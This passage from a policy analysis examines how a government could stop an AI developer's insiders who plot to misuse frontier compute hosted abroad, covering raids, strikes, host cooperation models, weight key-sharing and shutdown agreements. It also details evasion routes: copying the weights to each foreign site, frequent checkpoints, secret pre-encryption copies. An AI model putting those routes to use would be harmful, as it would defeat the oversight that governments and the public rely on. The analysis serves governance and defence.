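Some of the critics would rather protect AI sites than threaten them. Mazarr proposes hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the American AI industry so that no rival could disable it in a first strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the industry more resilient. That makes sense against China, but protecting a company's computers from a Chinese attack also makes the company harder for its own government to stop by force. A government that paid for such protection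 would therefore want a reliable way to switch the computers off from inside.

### Raids on foreign soil

A raid could capture the developer's leaders, its machines or both. Just Security explains that the UN Charter allows force only with the Security Council's authorisation or in necessary and proportionate self-defence against an armed attack under Article 51. Calling the raid an arrest would not make it lawful, because an arrest in the host country would also need that country's consent.

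The Security Council applied this rule in 1960, when it asked Israel to make reparation after Israeli agents abducted Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, from Argentina. Israel kept Eichmann, tried him and hanged him in 1962.

The United States has twice used its armed forces to seize a foreign ruler for trial on drug charges. In December 1989 it invaded Panama to capture General Manuel Noriega. Thousands of the troops who took part were already stationed there. Noriega took refuge in the Vatican's embassy and surrendered two weeks after the invasion began. President George H. W. Bush said that Panama's elected government had welcomed the operation, that Noriega's forces had killed an American serviceman, and that 35,000 Americans in Panama were in danger. The UN General Assembly still condemned the invasion as a flagrant violation of international law.

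The capture of Maduro on January 3, 2026 was much faster. American special forces took him and his wife from Caracas in less than 30 minutes, while other forces struck military targets around the city. Venezuelan officials said at least 80 people died. The United States had no invitation this time. Chatham House's *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026) calls the raid a clear violation of Venezuelan sovereignty and the UN Charter. Just Security agrees, arguing that drug trafficking cannot count as an armed attack because too many steps lie between a smuggler in Venezuela and a death in the United States.

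The Heritage Foundation's *Was Trump’s Maduro Operation Illegal?* defends the raid as legal, arguing that Maduro was not the president because Washington recognised his opponent, Edmundo González, as the winner of the 2024 election. On that view, removing Maduro did not attack Venezuela's political independence. Just Security answers that the consent that counts is that of the government which actually controls the territory. The Heritage argument would not apply to the UAE, whose rulers the United States recognises.

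American law would probably not stop a president who wanted to raid Abu Dhabi. Pompilio (2026), in *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*, describes a Justice Department memo defending the operation that captured Maduro. The department concluded that the operation was too limited to count as a war needing Congress's approval. According to KEYT, it reached no firm conclusion about international law, which it said does not restrict the president's power under domestic law to seize a suspect abroad. The House Republican Policy Committee relied on the memo to describe the raid as law enforcement. Two presidents have now acted on the 1989 opinion behind this reasoning, although Just Security considers that opinion mistaken.

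The United States would have a better claim to self-defence against conspirators in Abu Dhabi than it had against Maduro. If their model was breaking into American military networks or directing drones at officials, the site would be directly linked to the harm. It is less clear whether Washington could use force on the territory of a state that was not itself attacking. The United States holds, though many governments disagree, that it can if the host is unwilling or unable to stop the attack. A host that had openly refused to cut the power would count as unwilling, but one that was still checking the paperwork might not. It is also hard to call force necessary while the building's owner may still agree to close it, so slow cooperation would protect the conspirators legally as well as practically.

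Noriega and Maduro were hostile rulers of much weaker countries, and Washington had little goodwill to lose with either. The UAE is a partner, and if the United States staged a raid there, it could lose its air base at Al Dhafra, Emirati investment and the trust of other countries that host American troops. The precedents show that an American president may accept condemnation abroad to capture someone, but not that a president would raid a friendly country to do it. It would take an actual attempt to overthrow the American government to make such a raid worth those losses.

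Capturing the leaders might not stop the machines either. To stop them, soldiers would have to control or disable a large industrial site beside the host's forces, which would take longer and probably kill more people than capturing two people.

### Strikes

An air strike doesn't require control of the ground, but it is the hardest step to undo. It is legal only under the same two exceptions to the ban on force. The laws of war also protect civilian buildings and workers, and a large cluster in Abu Dhabi might serve Emirati hospitals and banks as well as the conspirators.

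In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international ban on frontier AI development whose members would be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recounts. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, a research institute. Such a treaty would make a strike more predictable, but its members could not by themselves make it lawful to bomb a country that had never joined.

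Israel destroyed an unfinished nuclear reactor near Baghdad in June 1981, arguing that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq then began a larger and better hidden program to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. A strike on one data center could likewise lead the conspirators or their host country to hide the next one.

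Bombing the site would at least put it out of use for a long time, as the Iranian strikes did to some of Amazon's data centers. But Iran was attacking countries it already regarded as enemies, whereas the United States would be bombing a country it was defending from Iran. Brookings warns that if enough important computing moves abroad, the United States may have to take on new commitments to protect it. American forces might then be guarding a building that a later president wanted to destroy.

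### A model of the shares

All five options become harder when the developer has sites in several countries. A simple model, with numbers chosen for illustration, shows when the extra countries matter.

Suppose the company has 80% of its compute at home, 12% in host A, 5% in host B and 3% in host C, and needs a share T of this original compute to carry on with its plan. If the home state seizes the compute on its territory, the company is left with 20%. If T is above 20%, the plan then fails without any other state having to act.

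If T is 10%, A must also act. Without A the company has 8% left, which is too little. B and C could not stop it without A, because A's 12% would be enough. If T is 5%, A alone no longer suffices, since B and C together still have 8%. Both A and B must act, which leaves C's 3%. (A and C would leave exactly 5%, just enough to carry on.)

Suppose A cooperates with probability 0.8, B with 0.95 and C with 0.9, and each decides independently. When several hosts must all act, the probability that they do is the product of their individual probabilities.

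| Share needed, T | Who must act after the home seizure | Chance of stopping the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Nobody else | 1 |
| 18% | Any one of A, B and C | 0.999 |
| 10% | A | 0.8 |
| 5% | A and B | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 |
| 2% | A, B and C | 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.68 |

When T falls from 10% to 5%, the home state needs help from two governments instead of one, but its chance of success drops by only four percentage points because B is so likely to help. If every host were as cooperative as B, the company would need fourteen hosts, each with enough compute to continue alone, to push that chance below one half. A single large site in a country that cooperates less than half the time would have the same effect, so the company should care more about finding one reluctant host than about adding many cooperative ones.

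T will probably fall over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better algorithms, better hardware and methods for training across scattered computers will eventually make large data centers unnecessary for work beyond today's frontier. If better methods halved the computing that a plan needed, a T of 10% would fall to 5%, and a second halving would lower it to 2.5%. The home state would then need all three hosts to cooperate, even if the company had not moved any chips.

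### Hosts that decide together

The calculation assumed that A and B decide independently, but both governments would look at the same American evidence and fear the same American sanctions. Both would probably act if the evidence was good, and both might refuse if it was thin.

For A and B, it hardly matters whether their decisions are linked. The chance that both act is 0.76 if they decide independently. Any link would keep it between 0.75, if their refusals never coincide, and 0.8, if B helps whenever A does.

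When a company has many host countries, it matters a great deal whether their decisions are linked. Suppose there are five, each with a 0.8 chance of cooperating, and all five must act. The home state succeeds only 33% of the time if they decide independently, but 80% of the time if they all follow the same evidence. Good evidence that Washington can share would therefore help more against a company spread across many countries than against one with a single foreign site.

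Links between the hosts' decisions can instead help the company. If any one host could stop the plan, as when T is 18%, the home state is almost certain to succeed when the hosts decide independently, but it loses its second and third chances if they all refuse together. B might also refuse because A has, hoping that it won't be the only country to face American sanctions.

The company could also be wrong to assume that its sites are independent. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the Iranian strikes disabled Amazon data centers that were meant to back each other up, so the standard recovery plans failed. A developer with sites in three Gulf states would have three governments to shield it from its home state, but one war could still stop all its work.

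### Delay

So far each host has either acted or refused. A host can also agree to act but do so too late, and such a delay changes the result more than adding a second host does.

Suppose the conspirators want to finish one computing job, such as a training run, that would take ten days on all of the company's compute. They have 100 days from the home seizure before their opponents' newer models make the result useless. To finish in time, they need an average of 10% of the original compute, so this is the case where T is 10% and only A must act.

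| What the hosts do | When the job is finished |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Day 50 |
| A shuts down at once | Day 125 |
| A shuts down on day 20 | Day 95 |
| A shuts down on day 35 | Day 73 |
| A shuts down on day 20 and B on day 40 | Day 187 |

Suppose a company has 100 days to finish a computing job that would take 50 days on all its computers. Country A hosts 60% of its computing power, and countries B and C host the rest. If A shuts down its share at once, the computers in B and C need 125 days to do the job, so the company misses its deadline. But if A waits until day 20, the company has already done 40% of the work, and the computers in B and C can finish the rest by day 95. A has a little under 17 days to act if its shutdown alone is to make the company miss the deadline.

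The UAE says it needs 35 days to handle a complete request for legal assistance, about twice the 16 days this example allows. If A always followed that procedure, its promise to cooperate would not help here. If A acted within 16 days in half the cases where it cooperated, the home state's chance of success would fall from 0.8 to 0.4.

Some work doesn't build up like this. Conspirators who need to run thousands of copies of a finished model at once, for instance to control drones, can no longer do so once their compute falls below the necessary level. A late shutdown still stops them, though it doesn't undo what they have already done.

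Estimates of how much time a government would have vary widely. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, thinks AI systems that do AI research on their own could make decisive progress within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, almost no government's normal procedures are fast enough. Forethought suggests that an advanced AI system could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. During a 35-day wait, it could then do between three and 35 years of thinking, though many plans would also need physical experiments or factories, which take much longer than thinking does.

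### Warning

Early warning can make up for a host state's slow procedure. If the home state learned of the plot 20 days before the seizure and sent its request to A at once, the 35-day procedure would end 15 days after the seizure, just in time. The home state could also stop chip deliveries and ask cloud companies to check who has copied the weights.

If the home state delayed its own raid for ten days to coordinate with A, the company could finish the whole job in California. With all its compute, the company completes a tenth of the job each day, compared with a fiftieth after the seizure. Waiting makes sense only if the work has not started, and the government may not know whether it has.

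Asking early carries other risks. The evidence will be weaker, so A is less likely to agree. Somebody in A's government may warn the company, and the conspirators could then start sooner, or move their leaders and a copy of the weights abroad before the police arrive. The more hosts the home state has to consult, the more people could leak the plan. A request based on a false suspicion would also make the next one less credible.

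### Work that needs every site

Spreading computers over several countries can make a company easier to stop. If a job fails whenever any site is missing, any one of the four governments in the example can end it. The home state could therefore end it by seizing the computers at home, without persuading any other government.

A developer might accept this weakness for ordinary business reasons, for example if it trained one very large model across all its data centers because none was big enough alone. Conspirators would try to avoid it by keeping a full copy of the weights, code and data at each foreign site and saving the state of the training run often, so that the remaining sites could continue more slowly after a seizure. An investigator who found full copies at a site that supposedly only served customers would have reason to ask why they were there.

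### When the home state can still act alone

The model leaves out arrests, frozen accounts and orders to American operators, all of which the home state can use without a foreign government's active help. Suppose these have a 0.7 chance of ending the work in time, and the host's slow cooperation has the 0.4 chance calculated above. If the two are independent, the plan works only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18, so the home state succeeds 82% of the time. If the leaders have already moved abroad and no American company runs the machines, the 0.7 might fall to 0.1, and the home state would succeed 46% of the time. Both figures probably overstate the home state's chances, because a host that delays a shutdown may also stop Oracle's staff from obeying an American order.

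Dividing a company among several countries thus prevents the home state from acting alone, short of force, only if the foreign share is large enough for the company's plan and other measures are too slow to stop it. A developer with 20% of its compute abroad meets the first condition if its plan needs 10%, but not if it needs 25%. It meets the second only if people willing to defy Washington can run the foreign sites without their American colleagues, suppliers and bank accounts for as long as the plan takes.

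The home state could still use force, and the number of host countries matters more for force than for requests. If T is 10%, an attack on the site in A would be enough. If T is 5%, American forces would have to disable the sites in A and B at nearly the same time, because an attack on one would warn the operators of the other. The president would also have to justify attacking two friendly countries instead of one.

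## Foreign hosting as a check on the home government, and rules for acting together

A home government can also abuse AI. A president might order a developer to monitor political opponents, or cut off an ally's access to American models to win an unrelated dispute. If every chip is on American territory, no other country can keep the models running. Computers abroad make it harder for the police to stop a company's insiders, but also harder for such a president to control who may use AI.

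### The case for allied democracies

Leicht thinks that the United States is still the best candidate to lead AI development, but that the worst version of its government would manage it poorly. He doesn't believe a company could move abroad entirely, so he wants American developers to place a large minority of their compute in allied democracies, which would serve as a backup if the US government overreached.

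He expects the hosts to gain leverage. A group of countries that could take 10% of the world's inference (the running of finished models for users) offline could push up prices everywhere, much as oil producers with single-digit shares of world supply have done. Reaching 10% would be hard, because all countries other than the United States and China together have about 18% of the world's AI compute, and the group would need more than half of that. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the European Union has less than 5%. Brookings lists the same leverage as a danger, because host states could use it against the United States in a crisis and moving the data centers back would be expensive.

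A host could also enforce contracts. If a developer promised a country its newest model and then withheld it, the country could shut down the developer's local data center. The threat of a shutdown would have helped only partly in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 because of a Commerce Department order. It couldn't have freed Anthropic from American law, but it would have made the order more damaging for Washington.

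Under Leicht's proposal, hosts would have to let developers train models as freely as they can in America, or the most important work would stay there. The US government would keep the right to limit what technology leaves the country, and Leicht suggests presenting the plan to it as investment in American companies.

The plan would protect an American developer's customers better than the developer itself. Suppose a developer with 15% of its compute in Canada refuses an unlawful order. The president could still have its leaders arrested and take over the 85% at home, and Canada could not control how he used it. But allied governments, journalists and the American opposition could keep using a model about as good as the president's if the Canadian site had a copy of the model and staff willing to run it.

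### Whether an authoritarian host provides the same check

Leicht would start with Canada and Europe and try to include Britain. The largest foreign project, however, is in Abu Dhabi, where Leicht's argument only partly holds.

An Emirati ruler can refuse an American order as easily as a Canadian prime minister can, and wants reliable access to AI just as much. But his decision will depend on his own interests, which may have little to do with whether the order is abusive. Sheikh Tahnoun's stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture ties him to the president whose power the site is supposed to limit. In Canada, a company could challenge a shutdown in court, and newspapers and opposition politicians could ask why the government had agreed to it.

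Phillips-Robins and his co-authors add that authoritarian states that lead in AI could use it for repression at home and military dominance abroad, and would be more likely to hide failures that cause accidents. This argument is mainly about which countries lead in AI, so it is weaker against a single campus with an American tenant, although that campus could still help the UAE watch its own population.

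A good host would carry out justified shutdown requests and refuse abusive ones. As an invented example, suppose a democratic host agrees to 90% of justified requests and 30% of abusive ones, while an authoritarian host agrees to 80% and 70%. The authoritarian host would be fairly useful against conspirators but would offer little protection against an abusive president. However, conspirators could use a democratic host's courts to delay a justified shutdown.

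### President Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad

On November 20, 2026, President Trump said that American companies could build data centers abroad but that he would put a "tremendous tax" on them if they did. He gave no details and said he hadn't yet told his own officials, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). He argued that otherwise "China will take all of them", according to Mollman's *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (2026).

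Trump's only example was a planned site in Finland. He didn't name the company, but Google had announced in September that it would invest €13 billion in four Finnish sites (Stan, 2026, *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*). Trump said that month that he disliked the plan. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, replied that he was not very worried (Suopanki, 2026, *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi*).

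As far as public sources show, the administration had not published a proposal for the tax by December 5. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) describes the threat as a new risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the Gulf. Essaid (2026) suggests in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* that the threat could instead give the region's own technology companies an edge.

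Only Congress can impose federal taxes (Bragg, 2026, *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*), and Democrats had just won control of Congress in the midterm elections. The president might try to charge companies in other ways. In August 2025 he gave Nvidia and its rival AMD licences to sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, according to Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* (2025). But the July 2026 rule ended the licence requirement for approved American companies in the UAE, so Commerce would have to restore it before the president could charge them for licences.

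A tariff would also work badly. The United States already has a 25% tariff on some advanced chips, with an exemption for American data centers, according to CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*. An import tariff doesn't apply to a chip that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to Abu Dhabi, because the chip never enters the United States.

The tax would work against the July rule. Trump has used the fear of China to justify both easier exports and the tax. In July 2025 he said that restrictions on AI exports had driven even friendly countries "into the arms of China", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive orders on AI exports and data centers* (2025). The July rule requires G42 to become an American company by April 2027, and the tax could then apply to the data centers it builds abroad.

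If the tax applied only to American owners, developers could avoid it by renting from foreign ones. The American government could then give shutdown orders to fewer companies. A company planning a power grab would probably just pay the tax.

### A minimum share of compute at home

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule set more precise limits. American companies that wanted general permission to install chips in most of the world would have had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States. They could have placed no more than a quarter outside a group of close allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group.

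Keeping half of the company's compute at home would do little against conspirators, who might need only 5% or 10% of it. The limit of 7% for each country is more useful. Two host countries would have to refuse American requests to protect a plan that needed 10%, though one would be enough for a plan that needed 5%.

A percentage limit also allows more chips as a company grows. At the end of 2025, 7% of OpenAI's computing power was about 122,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in about 24 days. If OpenAI grew to 29 million H100-equivalents, the same 7% would cover the whole Stargate UAE site. A limit on the number of chips in each country would avoid this, but Commerce would have to keep updating it as chips and training methods improved.

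Commerce could enforce either limit through export licences. It would have to count the chips a company rents as well as those it owns, because otherwise a developer could avoid the limit by renting all its chips from G42. A company could keep old chips running at home to improve its percentage. Neither limit would prevent it from sending a copy of its weights abroad.

A rule of this kind would still allow Leicht's plan. A developer could keep 60% of its compute at home and spread the rest over several democracies.

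### Limits on which work runs where

In August 2026 Brookings asked which assets and kinds of work may be located in which countries, and under what conditions. It hasn't proposed an answer yet, but plans a series of papers over nine months. It considers sites for developing frontier models especially sensitive, including sites that run finished models for research.

One possible rule would let developers run models in many countries but train new ones only at home or in a few trusted states. A stricter version would also keep each new model at home for its first six months, so any copy abroad would be somewhat out of date.

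Such a rule is hard to enforce because the same chips can do all of this work. A developer could switch a site from serving customers to training within days. Some training also looks much like serving customers, since the model spends most of its time writing answers that a program then grades. An inspector might need access to the site's records to tell the difference, and the host would have to let the inspector in.

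The government could instead require slower connections between the servers at sites that only serve customers. Each server could still run a model, but training a large one would take much longer. To get around this, the developer would have to buy and install new network equipment, which an inspector could see. Slower connections wouldn't help against conspirators who only want to run a model they already have.

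It would also take away part of what Leicht wants. Hosts that only served customers could still threaten to shut down the sites, but they couldn't make new models if Washington cut them off.

### Approved operators

The United States already approves some companies in advance. Its voluntary Data Center Validated End-User program allows chip exports to approved operators that follow strict compliance rules, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*. The July rule has its own list for the UAE.

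Commerce could also use these lists to ensure that someone other than the developer can shut down a site. A stricter rule would bar developers from operating the sites that run their own frontier models. The operator would have to show in regular tests that it could shut the site down both locally and from another country.

Commerce could enforce this by removing an operator from the list, but after a break, removal would stop only new chips. The host could also replace the operator's staff with its own. To slow a takeover, the rule could require the operator to own the chips and disable them before leaving.

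Approved operators also help an abusive home government. If every operator abroad has to obey Washington, foreign sites no longer limit what Washington can do. An operator from an allied democracy, such as a Canadian or French company, might be a reasonable compromise, because Washington would have to convince the company, and perhaps a court in its country, that a shutdown was lawful.

### Shared custody of the weights

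A developer can encrypt its weights and divide the key among several holders. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key so that it can be recovered even if one holder refuses to take part.

Suppose the key is the number 7. The person dividing it picks another number at random, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The developer receives the point (1, 10), the home government (2, 13) and the host government (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One of them alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, and they can require three or more pieces.

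If the developer, the host and the home government each hold one piece, and any two pieces are enough to run the model, the developer and the host can run it against the home government's will. This protects them from an abusive president, but it also protects conspirators who have a friendly host. If all three pieces are necessary, either government can stop the model alone, including for bad reasons. Giving a fourth piece to a court or an allied state would make it possible to require agreement from any three of the four holders.

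Custody needs secure hardware, because otherwise somebody could copy the unlocked weights while the model was running. The hardware could also make permission to run the model expire every week. A holder could then stop the model by refusing to renew the permission, without anyone having to enter the building.

The developer is the hardest party to control because it creates the weights. Its leaders could make a secret copy before anyone encrypted the official one. Preventing this would require inspectors to watch the training site from the start, or several engineers from different organisations to approve every copy. A host with enough time and skill might also break into the hardware. Even a perfect scheme covers only one model, so conspirators could run an open-weight model on the same chips.

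### An agreement to stop each other's sites

The home and host states could also agree in advance that each will stop a site at the other's justified request. No such agreement between the United States and the UAE is publicly known.

An agreement to act together would need a short deadline to be useful. The UAE's 35-day procedure for legal assistance was too slow in the earlier example of a job with a 100-day limit. An agreement could require the host to stop the site within 72 hours and examine the evidence afterwards. Similarly, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, lets a member state ask another to preserve electronic data quickly, before it sends the full request to hand the data over. The United States is a member, but the UAE isn't.

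Stopping the data center first would be affordable even if the request turned out to be mistaken. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors estimate that a 100-megawatt data center with recent Nvidia chips earns almost $200 million a month at full capacity. Three lost days at the 200-megawatt first phase of Stargate UAE would cost about $40 million, which the requesting state could promise to pay if it was wrong. Interrupting service to hospitals or banks that relied on the site would be a bigger problem, so they would need a backup elsewhere.

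The agreement would have to define "justified". The definition might cover attacks on a government, preparations for mass violence and defiance of a court order, and exclude contract disputes. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic in February 2026 would then clearly not qualify. The June order against Fable 5, which rested on a disputed security problem, would be a harder case.

Someone also has to apply the definition. If the requesting state decides, an abusive president can stop any site he likes, while a host state can use the decision to protect its tenant. A panel of three other states could decide by majority instead. The table uses the invented rates from above and assumes the states decide independently.

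| Who must agree | Democratic states: justified requests approved | Democratic states: abusive requests approved | Authoritarian states: justified requests approved | Authoritarian states: abusive requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 90% | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| Two of three | 97% | 22% | 90% | 78% |
| All three | 73% | 3% | 51% | 34% |

A panel of democratic states that decides by majority vote stops more conspirators and approves less abuse than a single democratic state does. A panel of authoritarian states also stops more conspirators than a single one does, but it approves more abuse, because each member approves most abusive requests. So the choice of members matters more than the voting rule. A panel's advantage would shrink if its members' decisions were linked.

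The host would still have to carry out the shutdown. It could say that it never received proper evidence, or stop the machines only after a copy of the weights had left the country. The United States could discourage refusal by delivering chips in small batches and pausing deliveries whenever the host broke the agreement. A developer might avoid the agreement by building in a country that hadn't signed it, so chip exports would have to be limited to countries that had.

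An equal agreement would also let the UAE ask Washington to stop a site in Texas, which would give a host some protection if the American government used AI to threaten it. Washington would be very unlikely to accept this for military sites, but it might for commercial data centers that the UAE has invested in.

### Whether strict rules drive developers away

Developers may respond to all these proposals by saying that strict rules at home will drive them abroad. CCIA, a technology lobby group, has estimated the effects of a related case, a 25% tariff on computing equipment. Such equipment makes up 78% of data center spending and 80% of it comes from abroad, so CCIA calculates that the tariff would raise costs by 15.6%, according to The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. CCIA expects companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about 20% of the capacity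 planned for 2026–2030, worth about $450 billion.

Most of that 20% does not come from companies moving abroad. CCIA discusses foreign alternatives mainly for the last 10% of the buildout, and expects companies to delay or move about a fifth of that, which is 2% of the total, or about $45 billion. CCIA also has an interest in a high estimate, and a tariff raises costs far more than most safety rules would.

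In the model by Phillips-Robins and his co-authors, a 100-megawatt American data center is worth about $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay costs it about $550 million, more than the $338 million it would lose without typical state tax breaks. The United States ranks second of ten countries for returns, behind the UAE, but a one-year delay would put it fifth. A safety rule that held up construction for a year could therefore drive some projects abroad, while a rule that required tests of a finished model wouldn't delay construction.

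Opposition to data centers is more likely to make companies move abroad. According to Bragg, voters chose to limit development in 52 of the 53 ballot measures on data centers up to November 2026. In August, the Democratic senator Ron Wyden proposed ending the investment tax breaks for data centers and adding a new tax on them (Wyden 2026). So American policy could push data centers out of the country while the president threatens to tax companies that leave.

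A developer that moves its data center abroad is still bound by rules that apply to what it sells. The European Union's AI Act covers companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they trained them. The United States could likewise require the same safety tests for every model on its market, and a developer in Abu Dhabi would have to pass them or give up its American customers. If Redwood Research is right that developers can't really leave, the threat to move abroad is even weaker.

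A rule about sales doesn't cover a model that a company never sells, and conspirators would probably keep their best model to themselves. To cover this case, a government would have to set conditions on something the company needs before it has a dangerous model, such as chips. It could allow chip deliveries only to developers that report their internal models and accept inspections at every site, at home and abroad.
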